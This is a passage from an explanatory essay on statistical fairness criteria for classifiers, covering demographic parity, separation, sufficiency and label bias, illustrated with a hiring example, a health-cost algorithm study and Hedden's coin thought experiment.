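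Suppose the employer in the hiring example selects the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B whom recruiters labelled as suited, so it satisfies separation but violates demographic parity. A review then finds that the recruiters wrongly labelled 20 people in group B as unsuited. Correcting these labels lowers the true positive rate in group B from 100% to 60% (30 of 50) without changing any decisions, so the employer now violates separation. The selection rates are still 60% and 30%. Correcting labels can therefore change whether a classifier satisfies separation, but not whether it satisfies demographic parity.

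### Measuring a gap and requiring equality

If an employer selected 60% of one group and 30% of another, the difference is a fact, but requiring the two rates to be equal is a value judgement. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Classification*, presents the statistical criteria as ways to highlight differences between groups, then separately discusses what reasons anyone might have to object to those differences.

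Criteria that use labels are normative too, because a difference in true positive rates is a fact, but a rule against such differences is a norm. Strotherm and colleagues' claim is therefore best read as being about where the target comes from. Under separation, the recorded labels determine which people must have equal chances, whereas demographic parity requires each group as a whole to have the same chance as every other group, regardless of those labels.

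Anyone who requires equality must also decide how much of it to require. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that a decision maker may enforce independence only partially, to trade it off against profit or a moral goal such as saving as many lives as possible. Choosing the tolerance ε in the relaxed versions of demographic parity is therefore partly a moral choice too.

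### How to choose between criteria

Strotherm and colleagues recommend separation or sufficiency if labels are available, representative and unbiased, and if it makes sense for the label to be related to group membership. Independence can be the better choice when the labels really differ between groups but the difference originates in discrimination. The software company in their example doesn't meet the conditions for separation or sufficiency, because it is hard to know whether a rejected applicant would have been suited to the job.

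If the labels are good enough, the choice between the remaining criteria depends on what a positive prediction leads to. Saleiro and colleagues, cited by Strotherm and colleagues, advise auditors to concentrate on false positives when a positive prediction leads to punishment, so that few people are punished wrongly. When it leads to help, they advise concentrating on false negatives, so that few people who need help go without.

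Strotherm and colleagues also warn that sufficiency can be manipulated. An employer can raise precision among women by hiring fewer of them and choosing only those with the highest scores. If precision among women was too low before, this brings the employer closer to equal precision while making women worse off.

Saleiro and colleagues have turned advice of this kind into a decision tree, as have Ruf and Detyniecki. The trees make the steps explicit, but the user still has to answer moral questions at the branches, such as whether a false accusation is worse than a missed offence.

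### Conservative and non-conservative criteria

*Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) credits the term "non-conservative" to *Group Fairness* (Räz, 2021). A criterion is conservative if every perfect classifier satisfies it, and non-conservative otherwise.

| Criterion | What a perfect classifier produces in each group | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Selection rate equal to the base rate | No |
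| Separation | True positive rate of 100%, false positive rate of 0% | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Positive labels for 100% of those selected and 0% of those rejected | Yes |

A conservative criterion never requires a change to the status quo, however extreme. If recruiters had labelled 60 people in group A and only one person in group B as suited, an employer could select exactly those 61 people and satisfy both separation and sufficiency.

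The word describes what a criterion permits, and a conservative criterion can permit other things as well. The lottery, for example, also satisfies separation.

A perfect classifier satisfies a conservative criterion however the auditor divides people into groups, but whether it satisfies demographic parity can depend on the division. Kim and colleagues' data on 129,457 borrowers from a Spanish company that makes loans of up to €700 illustrate this. The table compares repayment rates, which are also a perfect classifier's selection rates.

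| Groups compared | Repayment rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 64% and 65% | 0.98 |
| Single parents and everyone else | 59% and 65% | 0.91 |
| Married people under 25 and married people aged 25 or over | 52% and 66% | 0.79 |

The perfect classifier comes close to parity between women and men, but it narrowly fails the four-fifths rule when the auditor compares younger and older married people. Kim and colleagues took the age boundary from an earlier study, which had found that dividing people at 25 produced the most discrimination. An auditor who uses demographic parity therefore has to justify the choice of groups as well as the target.

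Calling a criterion "conservative" doesn't settle whether the status quo deserves protection. Räz re-examined the arguments against independence made in *Fairness Through Awareness* and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and concluded that the case against it is rather weak.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, use the same test with less neutral names. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. They apply the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and classify 13 as bias preserving and seven as bias transforming.

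| Result of the test | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect classifier always satisfies the metric | 11 | Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity, calibration |
| It does so if perfect prediction is possible without using group membership | 2 | Fairness through unawareness, causal discrimination |
| It can fail the metric | 7 | Demographic parity, conditional demographic parity, counterfactual fairness |

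The total of 13 includes the two conditional cases, but the definition requires a guarantee, so a strict count would be 11. Classifying these cases has caused some confusion. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) repeats the division into 13 and seven, but its list of the seven transforming metrics has eight entries, including fairness through unawareness.

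Wachter and colleagues chose the names because they regard much of the inequality in historical data as unjust. Past hiring decisions reflect the biases of past managers. Even a label that seems more objective, such as whether a new employee passed probation, may reflect a hostile workplace. A developer who requires only equal error rates treats these labels as a neutral starting point.

Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed in 2020 to produce school-leaving grades when the pandemic prevented in-person exams. The algorithm adjusted students' predicted grades to match their schools' past results. This capped the marks of strong students at schools with poor past results, and it disproportionately harmed poorer students and those from ethnic minorities. They argue that the algorithm worked as designed, because its purpose was to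 reproduce historical patterns. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions, which corrected the immediate problem but did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results.

Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people. They also think these metrics better match the aims of European discrimination law. They think the choice matters less when someone is only diagnosing or investigating a system.

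One weakness of the division is that a metric can count as "bias preserving" when there is no bias to preserve, as with a reliable test for an illness that is more common in one sex. The definition applies equally to prejudiced recruiters and to an accurate medical test, although the name suggests prejudice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on seeing at least some existing inequality as a problem. A reader could accept that premise for hiring and reject it for the illness.

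The choice between the 13 metrics can also change who gets a job. In the hiring example, an employer that chose the interview because it satisfies separation would select 31 people from group B, while one that chose the practical test because it satisfies sufficiency would select 20. Wachter and colleagues describe the choice as an engineering decision about how to balance errors, but the applicants would have good reason to see it as more than that.

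Conversely, a classifier can satisfy a bias-transforming metric and still reproduce bias. Suppose recruiters label 45% of each group as suited but consistently overlook the best people in group B. A perfect classifier repeats all their mistakes and still satisfies demographic parity. Conditional demographic parity can also be bias transforming in name only, if the chosen factor closely tracks the label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may choose factors that suit them, but argue that outsiders can at least inspect and dispute a published choice.

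### Trusting the label is also a value judgement

Criteria that use the label also involve value judgements. An employer that trains a model on sales figures has decided that sales figures are what makes a good employee. A manager who then requires equal true positive rates has also decided that only people with high predicted sales have a claim to equal chances. Wachter and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a metric that compares error rates has taken a position on which factor the decisions should depend on.

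The usual objections to demographic parity depend on such positions. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two, that parity reduces efficiency and that it is not meritocratic. The first can rest partly on arithmetic, since parity forces at least 30 errors in the hiring example, but those errors matter only if the label captures what the employer needs. The second depends on assuming that the label measures merit and that merit should decide who gets the job. Someone who rejects either assumption can support demographic parity without opposing rewards for merit.

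Kim and colleagues' analysis of loans shows how much moral reasoning can go into choosing a conservative criterion. They chose separation partly because it reflects the applicants' viewpoint, whereas sufficiency reflects the lender's. They also considered that a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, so false positives and false negatives both matter to the applicant. Another researcher could use the same data and labels but give more weight to the lender's viewpoint and choose sufficiency.

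Criteria that compare individuals have the same problem. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Grazioso and colleagues cite, observed that "treat like cases alike" is an empty rule until someone specifies which similarities matter. Strotherm and colleagues describe an employer who adds a bonus to the work experience of women who may have interrupted their careers to care for others. With the bonus, a woman with five years of experience might count as similar to a man with seven, but an employer who leaves it out is also deciding who is similar to whom.

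The families still differ in one way. Evidence can show that a label is inaccurate, for instance if people whom recruiters called unsuited do well at other companies, whereas no data about the applicants could show that selection rates ought to be equal. But data also can't show that accurate labels ought to decide who gets the job, so being able to check the labels gives a defender of separation only part of the argument they need.

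In practice, even this evidence is often missing. Wachter and colleagues point out that a bank rarely lends to people who fail its risk assessment, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. The bank might have to grant loans at random to find out whether a system in use satisfies equalized odds. Until then, its claim to equal error rates depends on older data and the assumption that nothing important has changed.

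### Pictures of doctors

Some outputs have no label to check them against. When a user asks an image generator for a picture of a doctor, a picture of either a woman or a man is correct, so an auditor cannot calculate true positive rates or precision for the sex of the people shown. The auditor can only count the women in a large number of pictures and compare their share with a target.

Suppose women make up 25% of the people in an image generator's training photos of doctors, 40% of the doctors in a country and 50% of that country's adults. The generator produces 100 pictures of doctors, and 30 of them show women.

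| Target | Share of women in the target | Generator compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos | 25% | 5 points above |
| Doctors in the country | 40% | 10 points below |
| Adults in the country | 50% | 20 points below |

The same 100 pictures show too many women by one standard and too few by the other two. A developer who chooses the training photos as the target accepts the recorded data as given, much like one who uses a conservative criterion. The share among real doctors describes the profession better, but it varies by country and over time. An equal share describes neither the photos nor the profession, and people who favour it usually want to avoid reinforcing a stereotype.

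In hiring, demographic parity gives each group the same share of the jobs as it has of the applicants. A picture generator has no applicants, so someone has to choose a population to use instead. For pictures of doctors, proportional representation means 40% women if that population is the country's doctors, and 50% if it is all adults. Both are forms of parity, and the purpose of the picture may help to decide between them. Illustrations in a report on the medical workforce might reasonably match the workforce, while a careers leaflet for schoolchildren might reasonably show women and men equally often.

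Even the actual share of women among doctors is a target that someone has to choose, because maximising accuracy one picture at a time does not produce it. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, and a picture counts as accurate if it matches the sex of a doctor drawn at random from that country. A generator that shows women 40% of the time is right in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of cases, while one that always shows men is right in 60%. The most accurate generator would therefore never show a woman. A language model that always continues a story about a doctor with the likelier pronoun would have the same flaw.

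### Questions with a correct answer that differs by group

Other requests do have a correct answer. All the signers of the US Declaration of Independence were men, so an image generator that showed equal numbers of women and men signing it would satisfy parity but be historically inaccurate.

Language models face many questions of this kind, and the question often names the group. A common way to test a model for bias is to change the group and check that the answer stays the same. This makes sense if the model is choosing between equally qualified job applicants, but it penalises correct answers when the facts differ between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer for men and women is wrong about one of them.

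They built a benchmark of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and tested ten language models. A good answer distinguishes between groups for some questions but not for others. Difference awareness is how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, which is roughly the true positive rate. Contextual awareness is how often the model is right to make a distinction when it makes one, which is roughly precision. A model that treated every group identically would do badly on difference awareness, even if it did well on an ordinary bias test.

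The results showed that difference awareness is distinct from the dimensions of fairness that existing tests measure, and that methods for reducing bias can make models worse at it. The models are now old, so their scores may be a poor guide to current systems. But the two kinds of test conflict regardless of which models are tested, because identical answers cannot all be correct when the correct answers differ.

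The benchmark also separates descriptive questions, which facts can settle, from normative ones, which depend on values. The draft question is descriptive, while whether it is more harmful to call Muslims terrorists than to call girls terrorists is normative. Wang and colleagues consider the first insult more harmful, and a model that treats the two as equivalent loses marks. The expected answer is still a label, but it records a moral judgement about which differences between groups matter.

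For the military draft, the law determines the label, and hardly anyone would want a model to misstate the law in order to treat women and men alike. But the label reflects only current law, under which the draft applies only to men. It does not show whether the draft should apply to women.

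## Whether the labels are right

The objection to demographic parity assumes that a decision is correct when it matches the label. This is true only if the label records what the decision should depend on, such as whether an applicant would do the job well. Otherwise a classifier can match every label and still be wrong about many people.

### Four kinds of label error

Some labels record past human decisions. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of a résumé-scoring system trained on a biased hiring manager's scores.

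Other labels stand in for something hard to measure, as sales figures do for being a good employee. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give the example of a university that uses graduation within six years as a stand-in for success. In medicine, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for a biased stand-in and asks reviewers to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

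Labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another. A judge sentencing a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested the person again. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. Recorded reoffending rates could therefore differ between the groups even if both reoffended at the same rate.

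Finally, labels may exist only for people who were selected. A bank that turns down risky applicants, for example, has repayment records only for the people it lent to. Each label may be accurate, but the borrowers may not be representative of everyone who applies. Several of these problems can occur together, as when arrest records are used as a proxy for crime and their errors also differ by group.

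Simple algebra shows which errors distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that a group's true base rate is p, that the record misses a share ν of its suited members, and that it wrongly counts a share ε of its unsuited members as suited. The recorded base rate is then

(1 − ν) × p + ε × (1 − p).

If the label error rates ν and ε are the same in both groups, the recorded gap in base rates is (1 − ν − ε) times the true gap. Such errors cannot create a gap where the true base rates are equal, and they shrink a real gap without reversing it if ν + ε is below 1. Errors that are more common in one group can create, widen or hide a gap.

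### The hiring example with wrong labels

In the hiring example, recruiters recorded 60 people in group A and 30 in group B as suited. Suppose they wrongly recorded another 30 suited people in group B as unsuited. The true base rate is then 60% in both groups. The table compares the classifier that matches the record with three that satisfy demographic parity. For each common selection rate, we assume that the employer chooses the best people available.

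| Classifier | Selected from A and B | Errors according to the record | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the record | 60 and 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Parity at 30% | 30 and 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Parity at 45% | 45 and 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Parity at 60% | 60 and 60 | 30 | 0 |

The classifier that matches the recorded labels perfectly rejects all 30 overlooked people. The classifier that selects 60 people from each group appears to make 30 errors when scored against those labels, but each one corrects a mistake by the recruiters.

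Parity at 60% produces this result only if the employer can find the right people. Suppose it accepts the 30 people in group B whom the recruiters approved, but can't tell the 30 overlooked people from the 40 unsuited ones. If it fills the other 30 places at random from those 70, about 13 of the people it picks will be suited. The employer will make about 34 errors, slightly more than if it followed the record.

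### Health costs as a label for illness

The best-known measured case of a bad label comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to help choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

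The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm's label was the total cost of a patient's care. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have found little wrong.

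But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the finding did not depend only on how doctors had recorded diagnoses.

This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poverty can still make care harder to reach, for example when patients lack transport or childcare, and that distrust and discrimination can reduce its use. Even a perfect prediction of costs would have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

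To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients.

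| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

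Demographic parity would have made the original problem worse. Black patients made up about 12% of the yearly records and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so their selection rate was already about 1.6 times that of white patients. Equal selection rates would have reduced their share of the records above the cutoff to about 12%. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients.

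### Three spaces and two assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, provide a vocabulary for such cases. They distinguish three spaces:

- The construct space contains the qualities that the decision should depend on, such as ability or illness.
- The observed space contains the data that represent those qualities, such as interview results or health costs.
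- The decision space contains the outputs, such as who gets the job or the extra care.

Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that decisions are fair rests on an assumption about it. One such assumption is "what you see is what you get", which formally means that the distances between people in the observed space differ from those in the construct space by at most a small amount. Another is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, even if they differ in the observed data.

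*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* points out that "we're all equal" could mean that people have equal abilities now, or that they were born with equal potential, which injustice may have kept some of them from developing. The mathematical results below concern the qualities people have now.

The two assumptions, often presented as opposites, can both be true. If they are, the recorded base rates are equal and a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity. Both can also be false, as they were at the hospital. Costs were an inaccurate measure of illness, and the groups were not equally ill. Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 1.2.

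### Which criterion fits which assumption

Yeom and Tschantz use these assumptions to explain why people disagree about fairness criteria. Let Y′ be the true quality, as opposed to the recorded label Y. "What you see is what you get" then means Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of group membership. A classifier shows what they call disparity amplification if its selection gap is larger than the true gap:

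|P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=b)| > |P(Y′=1 | A=a) − P(Y′=1 | A=b)|.

In their view, an assumption supports a criterion if it implies both that every classifier that satisfies the criterion avoids amplification and that every classifier that is right about Y′ satisfies the criterion.

| Criterion | If "we're all equal" is true | If "what you see is what you get" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Supported | Avoids amplification, but forces errors when base rates differ |
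| Equalized odds | Can allow amplification | Supported |

A classifier that satisfies demographic parity never amplifies a gap, because its selection gap is zero. If the true base rates are equal, a classifier that is right about everyone also has a selection gap of zero, so parity does not exclude it. Equalized odds limits the selection gap to the gap in the recorded labels, which prevents amplification if the labels are right. When the overlooked applicants are in group B, a classifier that reproduces all the recruiters' labels satisfies equalized odds on those labels, but its selection gap is 30 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

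Sufficiency fails this test even when the labels are right. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a classifier can satisfy sufficiency and still have almost the largest possible selection gap.

Avoiding amplification does not make a classifier fair, since an employer that satisfies parity can still choose carelessly from one group.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither assumption is likely to be exactly true in practice. They therefore introduce a number α between 0 and 1, which is the share of the recorded gap that is real:

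true gap = α × recorded gap.

The matching criterion limits the selection gap to α times the recorded gap. With α = 0 it is demographic parity, and with α = 1 it allows the whole recorded gap. In the hiring example, α = 1/3 would allow a selection gap of 10 percentage points. Setting α too low forces the employer to make errors, and setting it too high may allow amplification. An auditor cannot determine the right value from the recorded labels alone.

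The hiring example also shows how wrong the labels must be before parity can improve on them. Suppose the recruiters overlooked m suited people in group B and made no other mistakes. A classifier that matches the record perfectly then makes m errors. The true base rates are 60% and (30 + m)%, so by the bound given earlier, a classifier that satisfies parity makes at least 30 − m errors. If m is 10, following the record causes 10 errors and parity causes at least 20. If m is 20, following the record causes 20 errors and parity causes at least 10. Parity can do better only when m is above 15, that is, when less than half of the recorded gap is real.

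### When fairness constraints make a classifier more accurate

Developers often have only the flawed labels to train on. Blum and Stangl asked whether a fairness constraint, enforced on those labels, can still lead to the classifier that is most accurate on the true ones. They assume that:

- the data for group A are sound, and the bias affects only group B;
- the best obtainable classifier selects the same share of both groups and has the same error rate η in both, so the true base rates are equal;
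- each suited member of group B has the same chance of a wrong label or of being missing from the data, whatever their other features;
- the amount of training data is unlimited.

The hiring example shows how a constraint can help. Suppose 60 people in each group are suited and the applications reveal exactly who they are, but recruiters recorded a random 40 of the 60 in group B as unsuited. A suited applicant in group B then has a one in three chance of being labelled "suited". The classifier with the fewest errors against the recorded labels therefore rejects everyone in group B, including the 60 suited people.

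If the developer requires equal true positive rates, a classifier that rejects everyone in group B must also reject every applicant in group A whom the recruiters recorded as suited. This would cause 80 errors against the recorded labels, 60 in group A and 20 in group B, whereas selecting the 60 suited people in each group causes only 40. The developer therefore gets a classifier that is right about everyone, without knowing which labels were wrong.

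Blum and Stangl prove that, when the only problem is wrong labels, requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0,

where r is group B's share of the population and ν is the chance that a suited member of group B has a wrong label. If r is at most a quarter and η is below a third, this holds for any ν below 1. The sound data from the larger group then outweigh the bad labels.

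The right classifier fails equalized odds here because that criterion also requires equal false positive rates. Recruiters recorded 80 people in group B as unsuited, 40 of them wrongly. The right classifier selects those 40, so its false positive rate measured against the recruiters' labels is 50% in group B and zero in group A.

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails too. In their example, half of each group is suited, but half of the suited members of group B are missing from the training data. Only a third of the remaining members of group B are suited, so the right classifier selects 50% of group A and 33% of group B in that data, and a parity constraint rules it out.

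For wrong labels, their conclusion is too strong. Changing labels does not change who is in the data, so the right classifier still selects equal shares of both groups. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. If the features reveal exactly who is suited and the only bias is wrong labels in group B, the conditions reduce to

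r × ν < 1/2.

With 40 of 60 labels wrong and groups of equal size, the product is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so parity works. If group B made up 80% of applicants and recruiters overlooked 70% of its suited members, the product would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and parity would fail. The classifier with the fewest recorded errors under parity would then select nobody from either group.

Sharma and Deshpande also extend the result on equal true positive rates to cases where label noise varies from person to person, and to classifiers that can decline to decide uncertain cases. They acknowledge that their models of bias are too simple to represent real historical bias.

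The example assumes, as an important simplification, that the mistakes are random among suited members of group B. Suppose instead that recruiters overlooked 30 of them because they had attended a certain college. A model could learn this pattern and match the record perfectly. Under parity, common selection rates of 30%, 45% and 60% would then all produce 30 errors on the record, as in the table above. The developer would have no reason, based on the data, to prefer 60%, the only rate at which the employer can avoid true errors.

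A developer might try to repair the data by giving more weight to people in group B labeled "suited" until their share matches group A's. According to Blum and Stangl, this works if the data have either wrong labels or missing people, but can fail if they have both. Suppose a quarter of each group is suited, and group B has 240 members, 60 of them suited. Half of the suited members are wrongly labeled, and two thirds of the 180 unsuited members are missing. The data then contain 120 people from group B, 30 of them labeled "suited". This share is 25%, the same as group A's, so the developer sees nothing to correct. Yet rejecting everyone in group B would produce 30 recorded errors, the same number as selecting exactly the 60 suited people.

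### Better labels or no classifier

A critic of demographic parity can accept that labels are often wrong and argue for better labels instead. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, argue that developers could remove the health algorithm's link with race by changing the label, without a new statistical technique. An accurate label also identifies the people the old one missed, whereas parity specifies only how many people to select from each group.

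The critic can add that parity fully corrects the labels only if the true base rates are equal. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* reports that Friedler and colleagues recognised this limit. In one of their examples, the measurements are biased but the groups also differ in the construct space, so equal selection rates would still be discriminatory by their definition.

Sometimes there is independent evidence that true base rates are close. Blum and Stangl mention crimes that different groups commit at similar rates although their arrest rates differ greatly. Parity may then be a reasonable temporary measure while someone looks for a better label. At the hospital, the evidence suggested that illness did differ between the groups.

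Better labels can be expensive or impossible to get. The hospital already had diagnoses and test results, so the researchers could use illness as the label instead of costs. An employer has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. It could hire some of them on trial, which takes time, or ask new assessors to judge old applications without knowing anyone's group, which still relies on human judgement.

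If no adequate label exists, the employer could stop using a classifier, but people would then make the decisions, possibly the same recruiters who produced the bad labels. The health study suggests that human review may not correct much. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The doctors were not working independently of the algorithm, though, because its scores determined which patients they were asked to consider.

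Yeom and Tschantz prefer to treat a failed fairness criterion as a reason to investigate. They warn that forcing a model to satisfy the criterion treats the symptom and may introduce another kind of discrimination. In the hiring example, a selection gap of 30 percentage points would be good reason to check the recruiters' labels. At the hospital, the gap in selection rates favoured the group that the algorithm was underserving, so an investigator would have needed data on illness to find the problem.

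## Whether a classifier that is right about everyone is therefore fair

Suppose the labels are right. Exactly 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would do the job well, and the employer's classifier selects only those 90 people. The selection rates are still 60% and 30%. To conclude from this that demographic parity rules out a fair classifier, one must also show that selecting exactly these 90 people is fair.

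### Equal chances for equally suited people

One defence of the perfect classifier is based on merit. Because suited applicants can do the job, they have a claim to it that unsuited applicants lack, and belonging to group A or B adds nothing to that claim. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) criticises independence on the same grounds, since enforcing it can give groups with different levels of "merit" the same expected outcome.

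A related defence is that the perfect classifier treats people equally, since two people with the same label always receive the same decision, which parity may not guarantee. If the employer selects 30% of each group, a suited person has a 50% chance of the job in group A and a 100% chance in group B. If it selects 60% of each group, an unsuited person has no chance in group A and a 43% chance in group B (30 of 70). Sharad Goel makes a similar argument in a talk abstract published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He argues that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available, though he doesn't think this works everywhere.

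Equal treatment alone does not justify the perfect classifier. An employer that hired everybody, or only the unsuited, would also treat people with the same label alike. Defending the classifier also requires an appeal to merit, to explain why the suited people should get the jobs.

### Holding income fixed

Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, defend equalized odds by arguing from what a disappointed applicant could reasonably complain about. They start from an experiment with FairDream, a tool for people with no training in data science. FairDream looks for groups that a model selects less often, then retrains the model with heavier penalties for errors on those groups.

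In the experiment, a model predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers set the tool to reduce the gap in selection rates between younger and older adults. Retraining narrowed the gap, but the model ended up close to equalized odds and still far from parity.

| Age | Base rate | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
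| 17–29 | 15% | 16% | 89% | 3% |
| 29–37 | 65% | 59% | 88% | 4% |

This happened because the tool changed the size of the penalties but not what counted as an error. It penalized an error about a younger person eight times as heavily as one about an older person, so training strongly favored predicting younger people's incomes correctly and did not reward labeling low earners as high earners.

Suppose a bank lends to the people the model selects. A younger applicant might complain, "If I were in the older group, my chances would be much higher." Souverain and Égré reply that this is true only if the imagined older applicant also earns what older people typically earn. They think the proper test of the model is to change only age and keep income the same, in which case the applicant's chances hardly change. On their reading, the complaint compares two people drawn at random, one from each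 age group, who differ in income as well as age.

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, lets everything that group membership affects change along with it, rather than holding income fixed. Holding income fixed makes sense if the loan should depend on income. The argument therefore assumes that the label is the right basis for the decision, and someone who doubts this can still make the complaint.

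Souverain and Égré think accuracy is necessary for fairness, but that it may be sufficient only when a prediction concerns a matter of fact, such as income. Calling a borrower a "good risk" is partly an evaluation, and they see more reason to use parity for predictions of that kind. They also consider a model that predicts everyone's income perfectly, so that its predictions differ between age groups only because younger people earn less. They do not rule out intervening, because the gap may reveal a structural injustice, but they deny that it would show that the algorithm is unfair.

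### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a broader argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines a population in which each person receives a random coin and then goes to a randomly chosen room, A or B. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is marked with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm must predict whose coin will land heads.

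The algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It has no information about how the coin will land, and it ignores the room. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair, and no other could be expected to predict as well.

Room A contains 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B contains 10 people whose coins have a 0.6 chance of heads and 10 whose coins have a 0.4 chance. For simplicity, the coins land exactly in proportion to their biases, so 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

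| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (share predicted to get heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
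| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden tests 11 statistical criteria, and the algorithm violates ten, including demographic parity and both halves of equalized odds. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because in both rooms, among people with the same score, the share who get heads equals that score. The other measures differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are much more likely to land on one side than the other, while those in room B are close to even. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

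This algorithm makes 12 errors in 40 predictions, so it is not a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier would satisfy parity here because the base rates are equal. The thought experiment counts as much against equalized odds as against parity, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Hedden separately makes the familiar point that when base rates differ between groups, an omniscient algorithm would violate parity but "presumably" would not be unfair just because of that difference. This is an appeal to intuition, much like Hardt, Price and Srebro's remark about the ideal predictor.

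One could object that guesses about coins cannot be unfair because they affect nobody. Hedden replies that even if payments depended on the predictions, nobody would be treated worse because of their room. Similarly, if a lender randomly assigned real borrowers to two rooms and used a well-calibrated prediction of default, the algorithm would not be unfair to anyone because of their room, even if past injustice had shaped the borrowers' finances.

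This argument depends heavily on the random assignment. If the 40 people drew their rooms again, the selection rates would be unequal about three times in four, and nobody would look for a cause. With thousands of people in each room, the gap would nearly disappear. Chance does not produce a large and lasting gap between women and men. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect people's features and have been grounds for oppression, but answers that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. His example refutes the claim that every fair algorithm must satisfy parity between any two groups, but not a narrower claim about groups such as women and men.

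### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the numbers on the coins are unlike the probabilities that most algorithms use. Tossing a coin many times reveals its bias, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times to find out their chance of reoffending. To estimate a 50-year-old's risk of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers might instead follow 1,000 people of that age and use the share who died of it as each person's risk, which therefore depends largely on what happened to other people.

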